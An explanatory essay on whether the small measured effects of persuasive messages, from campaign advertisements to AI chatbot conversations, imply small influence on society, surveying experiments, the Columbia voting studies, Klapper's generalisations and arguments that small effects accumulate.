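# What small persuasion effects on individuals can and cannot show about influence on society

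## What is measured and what is being inferred

Persuasion research measures how much a message changes what people think or do. The message may be a television advertisement, a leaflet, a canvasser's visit or, in the newest experiments, a conversation with a chatbot. Researchers usually find that one message has a small effect, much of which fades within weeks. Some conclude that media and AI systems have little influence on society. Others accept the measurements but deny that this conclusion follows.

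In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign on 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks, they took a fresh representative sample of Americans and randomly assigned each person to watch either a campaign advertisement or one for car insurance. Everyone then rated the candidates on a five-point scale and said how they meant to vote. On average, a campaign advertisement moved the rating by 0.05 of a point in the direction its makers wanted, and vote intention by 0.7 of a percentage point.

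Yale University, where Coppock taught, announced this under the headline *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020). Near the end of the announcement, Coppock says that effects of this size "could make the difference between winning and losing a close election". (The announcement misprints the vote effect as 0.007 of a percentage point. The paper's chart gives 0.007 on a scale where 1 means everybody, which is 0.7 of a percentage point.) The headline and the remark are compatible, because the headline is about what one advertisement does to a viewer and the remark is about what might follow for a country. The dispute is about whether the second can be inferred from the first.

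### How a persuasion experiment works

An advertisement's effect on a voter is the difference between what the voter thinks after seeing it and what the same voter would have thought without it. *What's the Harm?* (2022), a paper on the statistics of experiments, writes this difference as Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the person's outcome with the treatment and Y(0) is the outcome without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes, because each voter either saw the advertisement or didn't.

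Random assignment gets round the problem by giving up on the single voter. If a coin toss decides who sees the advertisement, the people who see it and the people who don't will be alike on average in age, party, temper and everything else, measured or unmeasured. The second group, the control group, then stands in for what the first would have been like without the message:

average effect = average outcome in the treatment group − average outcome in the control group

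The individual effect of a message is the average change it causes in people's attitudes or behaviour, measured against people who did not receive it. If 46.0 per cent of the treatment group intend to vote for a candidate and 45.3 per cent of the control group do, the estimated effect is 0.7 of a percentage point. Despite its name, the individual effect is an average, and no one person need have changed by that amount.

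Chance also makes two groups differ a little when the message has no effect. With 500 people in each group, chance often produces gaps of three points in a vote share, so an effect of 0.7 points would be hard to detect. Coppock and colleagues therefore pooled 59 experimental comparisons into one estimate. Researchers express the remaining uncertainty as a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated so that, if they repeated the whole study many times, about 95 in 100 such ranges would contain the true value. For vote intention, the interval runs from roughly −0.7 to +2.1 percentage points. It includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant, but it also includes two points, which would be a large effect for a single commercial. The interval for the candidate's rating, about 0.01 to 0.09 of a scale point, excludes zero, so the evidence for some effect is better there.

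A measured persuasion effect depends as much on what the control group receives as on what the treatment group receives. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin (2026) notes that the persuasive effect of chatbots looks consistently large compared with no persuasion at all, smaller compared with a written persuasive text, and uncertain compared with a video advertisement. In the 2016 study, the control group watched a car-insurance commercial, but its members were also living through a presidential campaign that aired hundreds of thousands of political advertisements. The study therefore measured the effect of adding one more advertisement to the campaign. Coppock and colleagues state that they did not measure the effect of the campaign as a whole.

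Aggregate influence is the change in a whole population's opinions, behaviour or decisions that would not have happened without the messages. For campaign advertising in the United States, the control group would be an otherwise identical country without that advertising.

Most persuasion experiments also use forced exposure, meaning that the researchers make or pay participants to receive the message. Outside an experiment, people who watch a candidate's advertisement to the end may already like the candidate, so comparing viewers with non-viewers would confuse that liking with the advertisement's effect. Assigning who watches removes this confusion. The assignment evidently worked in the 2016 study, where 92 to 95 per cent of the treatment groups said afterwards that they had seen a campaign advertisement, against 2 to 4 per cent of the control groups. However, the result describes people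 who did receive the message and doesn't show how many would have chosen to receive it.

### Points on a scale and people who change sides

Many experiments, including most of those on AI, measure attitudes on a scale from 0 to 100. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 British adults talk with chatbots about political issues and state their agreement with a policy before and after. The average effect was 9.4 percentage points. This is an average shift along the scale, and it does not mean that 9.4 per cent of people changed their minds.

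A 5-point rise in a policy's average rating doesn't show how many people changed sides. Suppose 100 people rate the policy from 0 to 100, with 50 as the midpoint between opposing and supporting it. If everyone moves from 40 to 45, the average rises by 5 points and nobody changes sides. The average also rises by 5 points if everyone moves from 48 to 53, but then everyone changes sides. A 5-point rise means that 5 per cent of people changed sides only in an unusual case, such as 5 people moving from 0 to 100 while the other 95 stay put.

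Voting intention is different, because each person either names the candidate or does not. A rise of 0.7 of a percentage point therefore means seven more supporters in every thousand people. This is a net count, so seven people may have started supporting the candidate, or fifty-seven may have started while fifty stopped.

Researchers use "percentage points" for both kinds of measure, so the two are easy to confuse. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), says that political advertising shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point, while chatbots moved Americans' preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump by 2 to 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100. It suggests that AI persuasion operates on a different scale, but part of the difference comes from the change in units. A fairer comparison is with the 2016 advertisements, which moved candidate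 ratings by 0.05 of a point on a scale of 1 to 5, equivalent to about 1.2 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The chatbots' effect is still about twice as large, though the questions and the elections were not the same.

### One average, many patterns

An average effect of 1 point among 100 people could come from very different changes in opinion. Everyone might have moved 1 point, a slight shift across the whole group. One person might have moved 100 points, from complete rejection to complete acceptance, while the other 99 did not move at all. Or 60 people might have moved 5 points toward the message's position and 40 moved 5 points away from it, leaving the public more divided.

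*Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics* (2026) starts from the observation that an average may not reveal whether a treatment benefited a few people or nearly everyone. *Enhanced inference for distributions and quantiles of individual treatment effects* (2024) adds that a treatment can help on average while harming most people, if extreme effects on a tiny share pull the average up. The full distribution of effects cannot be known, because nobody can be observed both with and without the message, but the data do set limits on it. On a scale of 0 to 100, no one can move more than 100 points, so an average effect of 9.4 points means that the message raised the answers of at least 9.4 per cent of people. The average alone does not rule out that it raised everyone's.

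Researchers can also compute averages for separate groups. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, the effect was 15.2 points among people who had at first disagreed with the policy, well above the overall figure. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* cites a large field experiment in which social media campaigns had no average effect on the public but affected turnout differently across subgroups. Coppock and colleagues looked for such differences in 2016 and found little. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts, as did people in contested and safe states, and the researchers conclude that the small average was not the result of large opposing effects cancelling out. This is decent evidence against large hidden differences, but only for the traits they recorded. They note that they did not measure personality or interest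 in politics, for instance.

### What "influence on society" can mean

Even if we knew the average effect and the pattern behind it exactly, anyone making a claim about society would still need to say what has changed. Writers on persuasion have at least five different kinds of change in mind.

The simplest form of influence on society is a shift in average opinion, which is the closest to what an attitude experiment measures. Another is a changed election result. The size of the effect matters less here than the closeness of the race, so a small shift in opinion can change who governs while a much larger one may not. A candidate with 49.6 per cent in a two-way contest who takes 0.7 of a point from the opponent wins with 50.3, but a candidate with 45 per cent who gains the same amount still loses.

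Changed behaviour is a third sense, and it need not follow attitudes. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, paid British adults to talk with a chatbot that urged them to sign a real petition. These adults were more likely to sign than people who had chatted about something neutral, by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Prompting the chatbot to supply information was among the best ways to raise support for a petition but the worst of eight strategies for getting it signed. The correlation between effects on attitudes and on signing was close to zero in the first study (0.05) and weak in the second (0.18). The studies compared only 15 and 8 versions, so they could have missed a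 moderate correlation, and signing a petition takes little effort. Still, anyone who measured only attitudes would have picked the wrong version for getting signatures. They might also have missed the chatbot's effect on people who already agreed but had not yet acted, who accounted for most of the extra signatures.

Campaigns can also influence the public agenda, meaning which issues people argue about and which choices they believe they face. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 existing field experiments with nine new ones. Its best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have zero effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. According to HuffPost's *Traditional Campaign Tactics Are Basically A Waste Of Time, New Study Concludes*, the two researchers limited this finding to direct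 persuasion. They wrote that campaigns can still decide what voters have to choose between by changing positions, choosing when to reveal information and shaping media stories. An experiment that shows an advertisement to some voters and not to others cannot detect such effects, because they reach both groups alike.

The last sense is a change in the distribution of power. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) analysed 617 advertisements that 51 American campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 respondents. Some advertisements persuaded somewhat better than others, and it was hard to predict which. A campaign that can afford to test its advertisements and buy airtime for the winners therefore gets more from its money, so small differences between messages can widen a rich campaign's advantage over a poor one. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) raise a similar concern about whoever controls the most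 persuasive AI models. Both concerns could be justified even where average opinion barely moves.

An inference from small individual effects may therefore hold for one of these and fail for another. Kalla and Broockman's estimate of zero effect is good evidence that a leaflet or a canvasser's visit will not win over many voters in a general election, but it is poor evidence about which issues the election is fought over.

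### Four positions

People who study persuasion have answered the question of what small effects imply in four main ways.

1. Small measured effects mean small influence, because media mostly reinforce the opinions that people already hold (the "limited effects" view) and reach many of them only through talk with better-informed acquaintances (the "two-step flow").
2. Small effects add up, because, as Cunningham (2023), in *The Paradox of Small Effects*, argues, any one message is a tiny part of all the media and people that a person encounters in a lifetime.
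3. Individual attitude change is the wrong thing to measure, because media exert their influence on what people think about, what they do, which choices they are offered and who holds power.
4. Influence depends on the effect per person together with the number of people reached, and, according to *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, the number reached varies far more from message to message than the effect does.

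## The case that small effects mean small influence

Those who infer small influence from small effects rely both on experiments and on an explanation of why the effects are small. Most people come to a campaign with opinions they have held for years, pay attention mainly to messages that suit those opinions, and talk mostly with people who share them. A message can therefore do little to change their minds, whoever sends it. Sociologists at Columbia University developed this explanation in the 1940s and 1950s, and researchers who doubt that AI will transform elections still use much of it.

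### Erie County, 1940

Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet (1944), in *The People's Choice*, followed about 600 people in Erie County, Ohio, through the 1940 presidential campaign. Interviewers questioned the same people once a month during the seven months before the vote, a design called a panel. The researchers could therefore see who had changed between interviews and ask them what had happened, whereas two polls of different people would have shown only the net change.

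The Erie County study distinguished three effects a campaign might have on voters. It might activate undecided voters by leading them to the party that others of their religion, income and neighbourhood already supported. It might reinforce decided voters by giving them reasons to stay. Or it might convert voters from one party to the other. Most people who worry about propaganda have conversion in mind, but it was rare. Klapper's *What We Know About the Effects of Mass Communication* (1957) reports that reinforcement was about ten times as common as conversion in Erie County. In a more elaborate study of voters in Elmira, New York, during the 1948 election, it was nine times as common.

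These ratios are good evidence that few people changed parties during a campaign, but weaker evidence about what the campaign caused. Klapper equates reinforcement with "constancy of opinion", so a voter who favoured Willkie in May and still favoured him in October counts as reinforced. But that voter might have drifted to Roosevelt without Willkie's speeches and newspaper support, or might never have wavered even without them. The panel study could not distinguish between these possibilities because everyone in Erie County lived through the campaign and there was no control group. A ratio of ten to one also means that about one in eleven of the people in these two categories changed sides. That is a large group in a close election, though some would have switched in opposite directions and cancelled each other out.

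In *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, a textbook history of the field, Lowery and De Fleur note that researchers drew many general statements about mass communication from this one study, and that critics have since argued those statements are specific to Ohio in 1940. The Elmira result makes the low rate of conversion seem less peculiar to Ohio. Still, both studies followed presidential elections between two established parties, before most American homes had a television.

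The study's best-known idea, the two-step flow hypothesis, was unplanned. The researchers had set out to learn how newspapers and radio affected voters, but people explaining their decisions often mentioned conversations with others. The book therefore proposed that ideas pass from the media to "opinion leaders", who follow the news closely, and from them to acquaintances who follow it less. Elihu Katz, who later worked with Lazarsfeld on testing the hypothesis, called it the book's "brilliant afterthought" (*Communications Research Since Lazarsfeld*, 1987). Because the idea came late, the study had little direct evidence for it. The 600 people were sampled as separate individuals, so the researchers could ask a voter about an influential neighbour but had usually not interviewed the neighbour.

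### Decatur and the people in between

Katz and Lazarsfeld tried to fill that gap in *Personal Influence* (1955), which reported on interviews with about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois. Interviewers visited each woman twice in the summer of 1945. They asked whether she had recently changed her mind about a public issue, switched to a new household product, changed something about her clothes or hair, or chosen a film to see. If she had, they asked what led her to do it. When she named another person, the interviewers tried to find that person and ask about the same conversation. They also asked the women whether anyone had recently come to them for advice, as a second way to identify opinion leaders.

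The Elmira and Decatur researchers started from a decision and traced what had influenced it, counting the media among the causes. An experiment instead measures the effect of a given message. Klapper thought the researchers' approach was a great improvement on earlier studies, which had asked what a broadcast did to its audience as if the broadcast acted alone.

In Decatur, the women said other people influenced their everyday decisions more than newspapers, magazines or radio did. Katz and Lazarsfeld found opinion leaders in every social class, and the women often consulted one person about fashion and another about politics.

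How much this shows depends on whether people know what influenced them. A woman may remember a neighbour's recommendation and forget thirty advertisements for the same coffee. The neighbour may also have picked up her opinion from the radio, in which case the conversation was both a route for media influence and an alternative to it. The sociologist Todd Gitlin made roughly this criticism in 1978, and Katz replied that opinion leaders interpret and select what they hear before they pass it on. Katz recounts that researchers have since amended the hypothesis many times. They now allow for more than two steps and for talk between equals, and they apply the hypothesis more to influence than to information, since most people can get the news directly.

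The limited-effects position depends on the direction in which opinion leaders influence others. Leaders tend to be especially loyal to the values of their groups. Klapper inferred that they would usually defend the opinions their friends already held, so a message that contradicted the group would have to overcome resistance from its most committed members. He considered this a reasonable conjecture but knew of no study that had specifically documented it.

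### Klapper's rule and its exceptions

By the mid-1950s the research had become hard to summarise, because some studies seemed to show that the media could do very little and others that they could sell war bonds with great success. Klapper, who had worked at Lazarsfeld's research bureau at Columbia, proposed five generalisations to bring order to the findings and expanded on them in his book *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960).

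1. Mass communication seldom produces effects by itself. It usually works among and through other influences.
2. These other influences normally make it help to reinforce existing conditions.
3. When it does help to produce change, either the other influences are inactive or they are themselves pushing towards change.
4. In some situations it has direct effects.
5. Its effects also depend on the medium, the message and the circumstances, including whether people have a way to act on what they hear.

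Most of the evidence concerns the "other influences" in the second generalisation. People choose what to read and hear, interpret it to fit what they believe, and forget more of what doesn't fit. They join groups whose opinions they like, and risk losing friends if they abandon those opinions. Media companies that need a large audience avoid offending it, so much of what they offer already agrees with common beliefs.

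Klapper describes an experiment in which Kelley and Volkhart presented members of a group with messages that went against its norms. Members who valued their membership highly were more likely to reject the message, and there were signs that members resisted more when the issue mattered to the group. This supports the theory better than the Erie County ratio can, because it shows that resistance varied with attachment to the group, which is supposed to cause it. Klapper adds that the findings were "not absolutely clear cut".

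The slogan that media reinforce and do not convert reflects only the second generalisation and omits the limits Klapper placed on the argument. He was discussing the short-term effects that campaigns aim at. He expressly excluded slow processes, such as the building of religious values, and also left out most commercial advertising. Even within those limits, he described several situations in which the media do change people.

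The media can form opinions quite effectively on new issues, because people who have never thought about a subject have no opinion to protect, their friends have no agreed view, and opinion leaders are not yet ready to lead. Researchers of the time also described "monopoly propaganda", a message that many sources repeat and no one opposes. Klapper accepted that this is widely effective. He attributed its effect to the media and all the other influences pushing the same way, and he thought it possible only for views that already had wide approval.

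Groups do not always protect their members' opinions. German and North Korean soldiers ignored American propaganda while their units held together, but became receptive to it once the units fell apart. In an experiment by McKeachie on racial attitudes, some participants discovered during a discussion that they had misjudged what their own group thought. Most of them then moved towards the group's actual norm, which was also the direction the message recommended, so the pressure to conform that normally blocks persuasion made the message more persuasive.

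Klapper ended by warning that the greatest danger of his own approach was "blindly minimizing" what mass communication can do. The media can give the same message to a huge cross-section of the population, which no neighbour or opinion leader can do, and he expected this to have effects of its own.

Thirty years later Katz judged that the original findings still held. In his view, advertisers, politicians and some academics still believed that campaigns could change opinions on a massive scale, despite continued evidence against it. But his claim was limited to campaigns, and he objected to critics who treated the Columbia research as defining all media effects as short-run changes in individual opinion.

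People who hold this position often say that early researchers believed the media could inject opinions into a helpless audience like a hypodermic needle, until the voting studies proved them wrong. Jensen and Neuman (2024), in *The Effects of Elihu Katz*, report that historians of the field have rejected this account. The correction doesn't affect the voting studies' findings, but it changes what they seem to have refuted. A campaign that converts one voter in eleven looks weak if the media were expected to be all-powerful, but less so when compared with the margins by which candidates win elections.

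### What controlled experiments added

The Columbia researchers had no control group. Kalla and Broockman's 2018 review of campaign contact covered many field experiments that had one. In these experiments, the campaign visits, phones or writes to randomly chosen voters at home as it normally would, so the results include people who don't open the door or who throw the leaflet away. This avoids much of the artificiality of forced exposure.

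Most of the earlier experiments had too few participants to detect a small effect of a personal visit, so the review's estimate of zero for general elections would mean little if it relied on them alone. But Kalla and Broockman's own new experiments increased the statistical evidence on personal contact tenfold, and their average effect was also zero.

The exceptions fit Klapper's account well. Contact persuaded people when a candidate had taken an unusually unpopular position and the campaign had worked hard to find voters who might care about it. Contact also had an effect when it came early and researchers measured the result immediately, but that effect faded before election day, and the same kind of contact usually stopped working as the election approached. Campaigns did better in primaries and ballot measure votes, where Klapper's account implies more persuasion because voters can't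 simply follow the party label.

In their study of 2016 advertisements, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found similarly small effects whether the advertisements were attacks or positive, came from candidates or outside groups, ran in the primaries or the general election, and ran early or late. The study could not rule out modest differences between these settings, but it is evidence against the idea that the right advertisement at the right moment has a large effect even though the average one does little.

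The small effect of these advertisements on candidate ratings is compatible with the estimate of zero effect for campaign contact. Coppock and colleagues questioned viewers soon after they watched, whereas Kalla and Broockman's voters might have ignored the contact, and most of them answered later. An advertisement may also slightly improve a viewer's impression of a candidate without changing which party the viewer votes for.

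*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) adds evidence from outside elections, citing a review of 751 estimates of how brand advertising affects sales in the short term. The average elasticity, the percentage change in sales that follows a 1 per cent increase in advertising, was 0.12 and the median was 0.05. Elasticities had declined over time. At the average, a company that spent 10 per cent more on advertising would sell about 1.2 per cent more. Like the study of 2016 advertisements, though, these estimates measure the effect of a little more advertising, not of advertising as a whole.

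Simon and Altay also cite research showing that fact-checks reliably make people's factual beliefs more accurate but have negligible effects on how they feel about a candidate or intend to vote. A voter can learn that a favourite politician lied and still support that politician. So even a message that succeeds in changing people's beliefs may not change how they vote.

People can still be persuaded, and Simon and Altay do not claim otherwise. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, people quickly accepted that the country was at war, although few had seen any fighting. They believed it because many sources they trusted agreed. This is media influence on a very large scale, but it has little to do with the experiments, which test whether an interested party can move people on a question where trusted sources disagree and people have already taken sides.

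### Why cheaper messages might change little

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) dispute the common fear that AI will multiply the influence of propaganda because it can produce articles, images and personalised arguments at almost no cost. They argue that the cost of production was never the main obstacle. A false story affects nobody until somebody sees it, and people cannot pay attention to more stories just because more are produced.

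They argue that a larger supply of misinformation would increase consumption only if people now wanted more than they could find. But false stories are already plentiful and free, and most go unnoticed. The average internet user consumes very little misinformation, while a small and very active minority consumes a great deal. Members of that minority have no special access to it, but they tend to distrust institutions or be strong partisans, and they look for stories that suit them. Simon and colleagues point out that conspiracy theories are about equally available online across the world but are more popular in more corrupt countries, which one would not expect if supply were what mattered.

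Better-made falsehoods would also fail to reach most people, who get their news from a few mainstream outlets. AI can also help journalists improve accurate news. Because people encounter far more reliable content than misleading content, Simon and colleagues estimate that AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it raised the appeal of reliable news to tip the balance towards misinformation. Personalised messages still have to reach their intended readers, and generating the text with AI does not make delivery cheaper. When Simon and colleagues wrote, the evidence that tailoring makes political messages more persuasive was mixed.

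Simon and Altay extend the argument to elections. Party loyalty, often formed early in life, shapes how people interpret political news. Voters receive so many messages during a campaign that one more makes little difference. Politicians who want to mislead can usually do so well enough with an old photograph taken out of context or a false statement. Simon and Altay also argue that AI's predicted effects did not appear in the 2024 elections. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) make a similar forecast in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed. They expect most people to go on consuming little political news even if AI use becomes widespread, and lasting changes in public opinion to remain difficult to produce at scale.

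The argument about demand was made about AI-written stories, which compete for a reader's attention with everything else on a screen, and it is most convincing there. It is less convincing for chatbots, because someone who asks a chatbot about a tax proposal has already given it their attention and may not want propaganda at all. In 2023 Simon and colleagues mentioned that chatbots might form relationships with people and then mislead them, but set this aside as entirely speculative. Two years later Simon and Altay included relationships with AI systems, and the use of chatbots to find information, among the six main fears they set out to answer. One of their replies was that only 7 per cent of people in a 2024 survey used generative AI for political news and information. That was a fair point about 2024, but how people get political information can change quickly.

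Misinformation is also only one kind of persuasive material. Simon and Altay accept that conversations with AI can shift opinions considerably, for example by reducing belief in conspiracy theories or concern about a vaccine. They reply that researchers paid the participants to have these conversations, that good existing messages could often work as well, and that getting people to talk to a chatbot cost more than reaching them by the usual means.

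Part of that reply is now out of date. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from four companies in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Kalla also helped establish the estimate of zero for campaign contact, so he isn't someone inclined to exaggerate persuasion. The comparison on cost is no longer simple either. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026), a news report on two other survey experiments, gives an estimated cost of $48 to $75 per voter for chatbot persuasion, against $100 for traditional methods. The same experiments suggested that traditional methods were still easier to use on a large scale.

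A defender of the position can accept these results and still hold it. Campaign advertisements have such small effects that a chatbot can outperform them without being powerful, and participants in a survey experiment have already agreed to take part. The results weaken the claim that AI messages are no more persuasive than ordinary ones, but not the claim that few people will give them their attention. The case therefore has to depend more on attention than it did in 2023.

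These writers qualify their forecast. Simon and colleagues rely mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and say they can't rule out larger harms elsewhere. Nyhan and colleagues expect AI to matter most where it makes it easier to monitor people and produce content for actors who previously lacked the means, and where governments control its development and can build their preferred account of events into it. The second case resembles the monopoly propaganda of Klapper's time, because a citizen who hears the same version from the newspaper, the school and the chatbot has no rival source to compare it with.

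### The argument as premises and conclusion

The full inference, set out below, has six premises. Its supporters state and defend the first three but usually leave the other three unstated, although the conclusion depends on them.

1. On questions where people already have opinions, one persuasive message changes the average attitude or vote very little, and much of the change fades.
2. People have limited attention and give most of it to sources they already trust or agree with.
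3. Cheaper production increases the number of messages in existence but hardly increases the number that people take in.
4. *Unstated:* the effects of separate messages do not accumulate into a large one.
5. *Unstated:* the effects do not spread far beyond the people who receive the message.
6. *Unstated:* rival messages are not hiding a larger effect.

Therefore, persuasive messages, including those made with AI, have little influence on the opinions and decisions of society.

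The conclusion also assumes that influence on society would appear as a change in attitudes or votes. Someone who rejects that assumption can accept all six premises and still deny the conclusion.

Supporters have done most to defend the fourth premise. Simon and Altay raise the objection that small effects could add up, and answer it with a field experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues (2023), in which more than 1.7 million American voters received an average of 754 political advertisements each on social media over eight months. If small effects simply added up, 754 advertisements should have had a large effect, but the researchers found only very small differences in turnout. This is much better evidence than any experiment with a single advertisement can provide. However, it concerns one campaign, and the finding is about whether people voted. Eight months is also short compared with the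 years over which people form a party loyalty or a religious belief, the sort of slow process that Klapper had left out.

The fifth premise is in tension with an argument that supporters of the position have used. They have cited the two-step flow to explain why media have little effect, since friends and opinion leaders stand between the message and most of the public. But if opinion leaders pass on what they hear, a message that persuades one of them may also reach ten people who never saw it. An experiment that measures only the people who received the message would miss those ten. Conversation can therefore reduce or multiply a message's influence, depending on what the leaders choose to repeat. Klapper's suggestion that they mostly defend existing opinions would settle the question if it were true, but he offered it only as a conjecture.

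The sixth premise matters because nearly all the evidence comes from contests with two well-funded sides. Suppose each party's campaign moves the vote 3 percentage points in its own favour. The result is the same as if neither had campaigned, and a panel study like the one in Erie County would find mostly constancy. Yet either party would lose 3 points if it alone stopped campaigning. Klapper himself noted that constancy was the main result when the media carried both sides of an issue, and that propaganda without opposition was widely effective. His evidence therefore supports small influence where rivals answer each other, but gives much less support for it where one side speaks alone.

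## The case that small effects add up

Those who hold the second position think the effects of separate messages add up. They accept that one advertisement does almost nothing to one voter, but they do not conclude that a lifetime of messages does little.

Cunningham, who had worked at social media companies, uses the idea that small effects add up to explain a puzzle. In good studies, people's attitudes hardly respond to the media or to the people around them. Yet attitudes differ enormously between countries and periods, on religion, politics, race, sexuality, how many children to have, and even whether rice, wheat or corn is best. Cunningham doubts that economic circumstances explain these differences, because people who migrate face new prices and incomes but typically keep their attitudes for decades. Genes change far too slowly to explain them. He concludes that media and other people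 must be substantial causes.

Laws, wars and people's own experience also differ between countries and could explain some of the variation, but Cunningham doesn't discuss them. He treats media and other people together, so we can't use his argument to work out how much to credit to television and how much to parents. Evidence from migrants also complicates his argument. Someone who moves country changes newspapers, television channels and neighbours as well as income, so if attitudes survive decades of this, later messages probably matter much less than those of childhood. Still, his argument requires only that messages and other people explain a good part of the variation, which is hard to deny. For example, children learn religion from other people, so a child raised in Bangkok is likely to become a Buddhist and a child raised in Warsaw a Catholic.

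Cunningham attributes the small results to researchers changing very little of what people are exposed to. Studies of randomly assigned roommates usually find little influence, but a roommate is a small part of the people and ideas a student meets. Most media studies change only a single-digit percentage of a person's lifetime exposure to media. Suppose a study changes 1 per cent of someone's exposure and moves an attitude by half a point on a scale of 0 to 100. If effects grew in proportion to exposure, changing all of it would move the attitude by 50 points. Most objections to this position are reasons to doubt that effects grow in proportion.

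### Cunningham's four conditions

Cunningham lists four conditions that would reconcile small measured effects with large differences between societies.

Small effects add up over the years only if they last. How long an effect lasts can be described by its half-life, the time it takes to shrink to half its size. If what people hear as children still shapes their views as adults, forty years of messages can build on one another, but if each effect disappears within two weeks, only the messages from the last two weeks matter.

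Influence between people must travel through many weak links as well as a few strong ones. If people took their opinions only from their families, the rest of society would barely influence them. But if they also take a little from each of the hundreds of other people they meet or hear about, a study of the influence of any one of those people will find almost no effect. Cunningham saw an extreme case in his own industry. One person has a tiny effect on whether another uses Facebook, yet people use Facebook only because other people do.

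Persuasion can also work indirectly. Campaign advertisements may shape a viewer's politics less than the assumptions in other programmes do, such as police dramas in which the officers are nearly always right. An experiment on advertisements doesn't measure the influence of those assumptions, because it doesn't change viewers' exposure to them.

The last condition is that attitudes depend on the average of what people have heard, not the total. Suppose someone's support for a policy, from 0 to 100, equals the percentage of favourable messages among those they have heard about it. After 10,000 messages, half of them favourable, support stands at 50, and one more favourable message raises it to 50.005. But if all 10,000 had been favourable, support would be 100, so the messages together have an enormous effect even though the next one has almost none. After only ten messages, half of them favourable,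 one more favourable message would raise support from 50 to 54.5. That fits Klapper's observation that the media easily create opinions on new issues.

If attitudes follow the average of the messages people hear, a thousand extra messages from each side change nothing when opinion is evenly divided. A campaign has to make up a large share of those messages, and sending a great many may not achieve that. The 754 advertisements per voter in Aggarwal and colleagues' field experiment might have done little because those voters saw many thousands of other messages in the same eight months. By the same reasoning, an AI system that supplied much of a person's information could influence that person far more than an experiment with one conversation would show. But a defender of this view can explain away almost any disappointing result by saying that the messages were too small a share. To make the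 claim testable, they would have to say in advance what share would be enough, and Cunningham doesn't name one.

### One turn at bat

The standard example of a tiny influence that decides a large outcome comes from baseball. In *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, Abelson (1985) asked how much a batter's skill explains whether he gets a hit in a single turn at bat. The average player in the American major leagues gets a hit in about 27 per cent of his turns, and the standard deviation across players (their typical distance from that average) is about 2.5 percentage points.

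Psychologists often judge a cause by the share of an outcome's variance that it explains, where variance is the square of the standard deviation. The variance due to skill is 0.025², or 0.000625. If the outcome is 1 for a hit and 0 for no hit, its total variance is 0.27 × 0.73, or about 0.197. Therefore:

share explained by skill = 0.000625 / 0.197 ≈ 0.003

That is about a third of 1 per cent. Abelson asked psychologists at Yale to guess the figure, and the median of their 61 answers was 25 per cent, about 75 times the actual figure.

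Skill still matters a great deal over a season, because a player bats several hundred times and luck tends to even out over that many turns, while skill persists. In a 1986 reply to Abelson that he never submitted to a journal, the biostatistician James Hanley divided the variance due to luck by the number of turns and showed that, after 400 turns, skill explains about 55 per cent of the variance in players' records. Teams benefit further from skill because they score runs by combining several hits.

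Abelson's baseball example is good evidence that the share of variance explained is a poor guide to importance, but it is no evidence for his suggestion that the persuasive effects of advertising might accumulate in a similar way. He contrasts a good batter, who gets 32 hits in 100 turns, with a poor one, who gets 22. That is a difference of ten percentage points in the chance of a hit on each turn, far more than the effect of the average political advertisement. Skill explains little of the variance in a single turn because the result is mostly luck, even though skill makes a large difference to the chance of a hit. A hit also stays in the record, whereas a change of attitude may fade before the next message arrives.

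Hanley advised researchers to let a tiny effect accumulate and then measure the result, rather than measure it first and hope that it accumulates.

### Influences that everybody shares

Hanley also saw a parallel in the work of the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, and quoted his paper *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985). Rose described a "prevention paradox", in which a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person who takes part, because most of them would have stayed healthy anyway. Hanley illustrated the statistics with invented figures for lung cancer. Suppose that half of a population smokes, and that 9 per cent of smokers and 1 per cent of non-smokers develop the disease. Smoking then explains only 3.4 per cent of the variance in who becomes ill, but in a population of a million it accounts for 40,000 extra cases.

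Rose distinguished the question of why some people in a country have high blood pressure from the question of why high blood pressure is common in one country and rare in another. The two questions need different studies and may have different answers. This matters for persuasion because most experiments compare people within one country, who share much of the same media. Such comparisons will miss an influence that reaches everyone equally, because it can't explain why a voter disagrees with their neighbours, even if it explains why the whole country disagrees with another.

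George Gerbner built a theory of television around small influences that add up. In a chapter of Bryant and Zillmann's *Media Effects* (2002), he and four colleagues object to treating an effect as "short-run individual change". The television in a typical American home was then on for about seven hours a day. Gerbner and his colleagues thought that news, drama and commercials repeated much the same picture of the world, and that people who had lived with this picture since infancy came to share it. They called this process cultivation. It may keep a whole population's views stable and alike without converting anyone.

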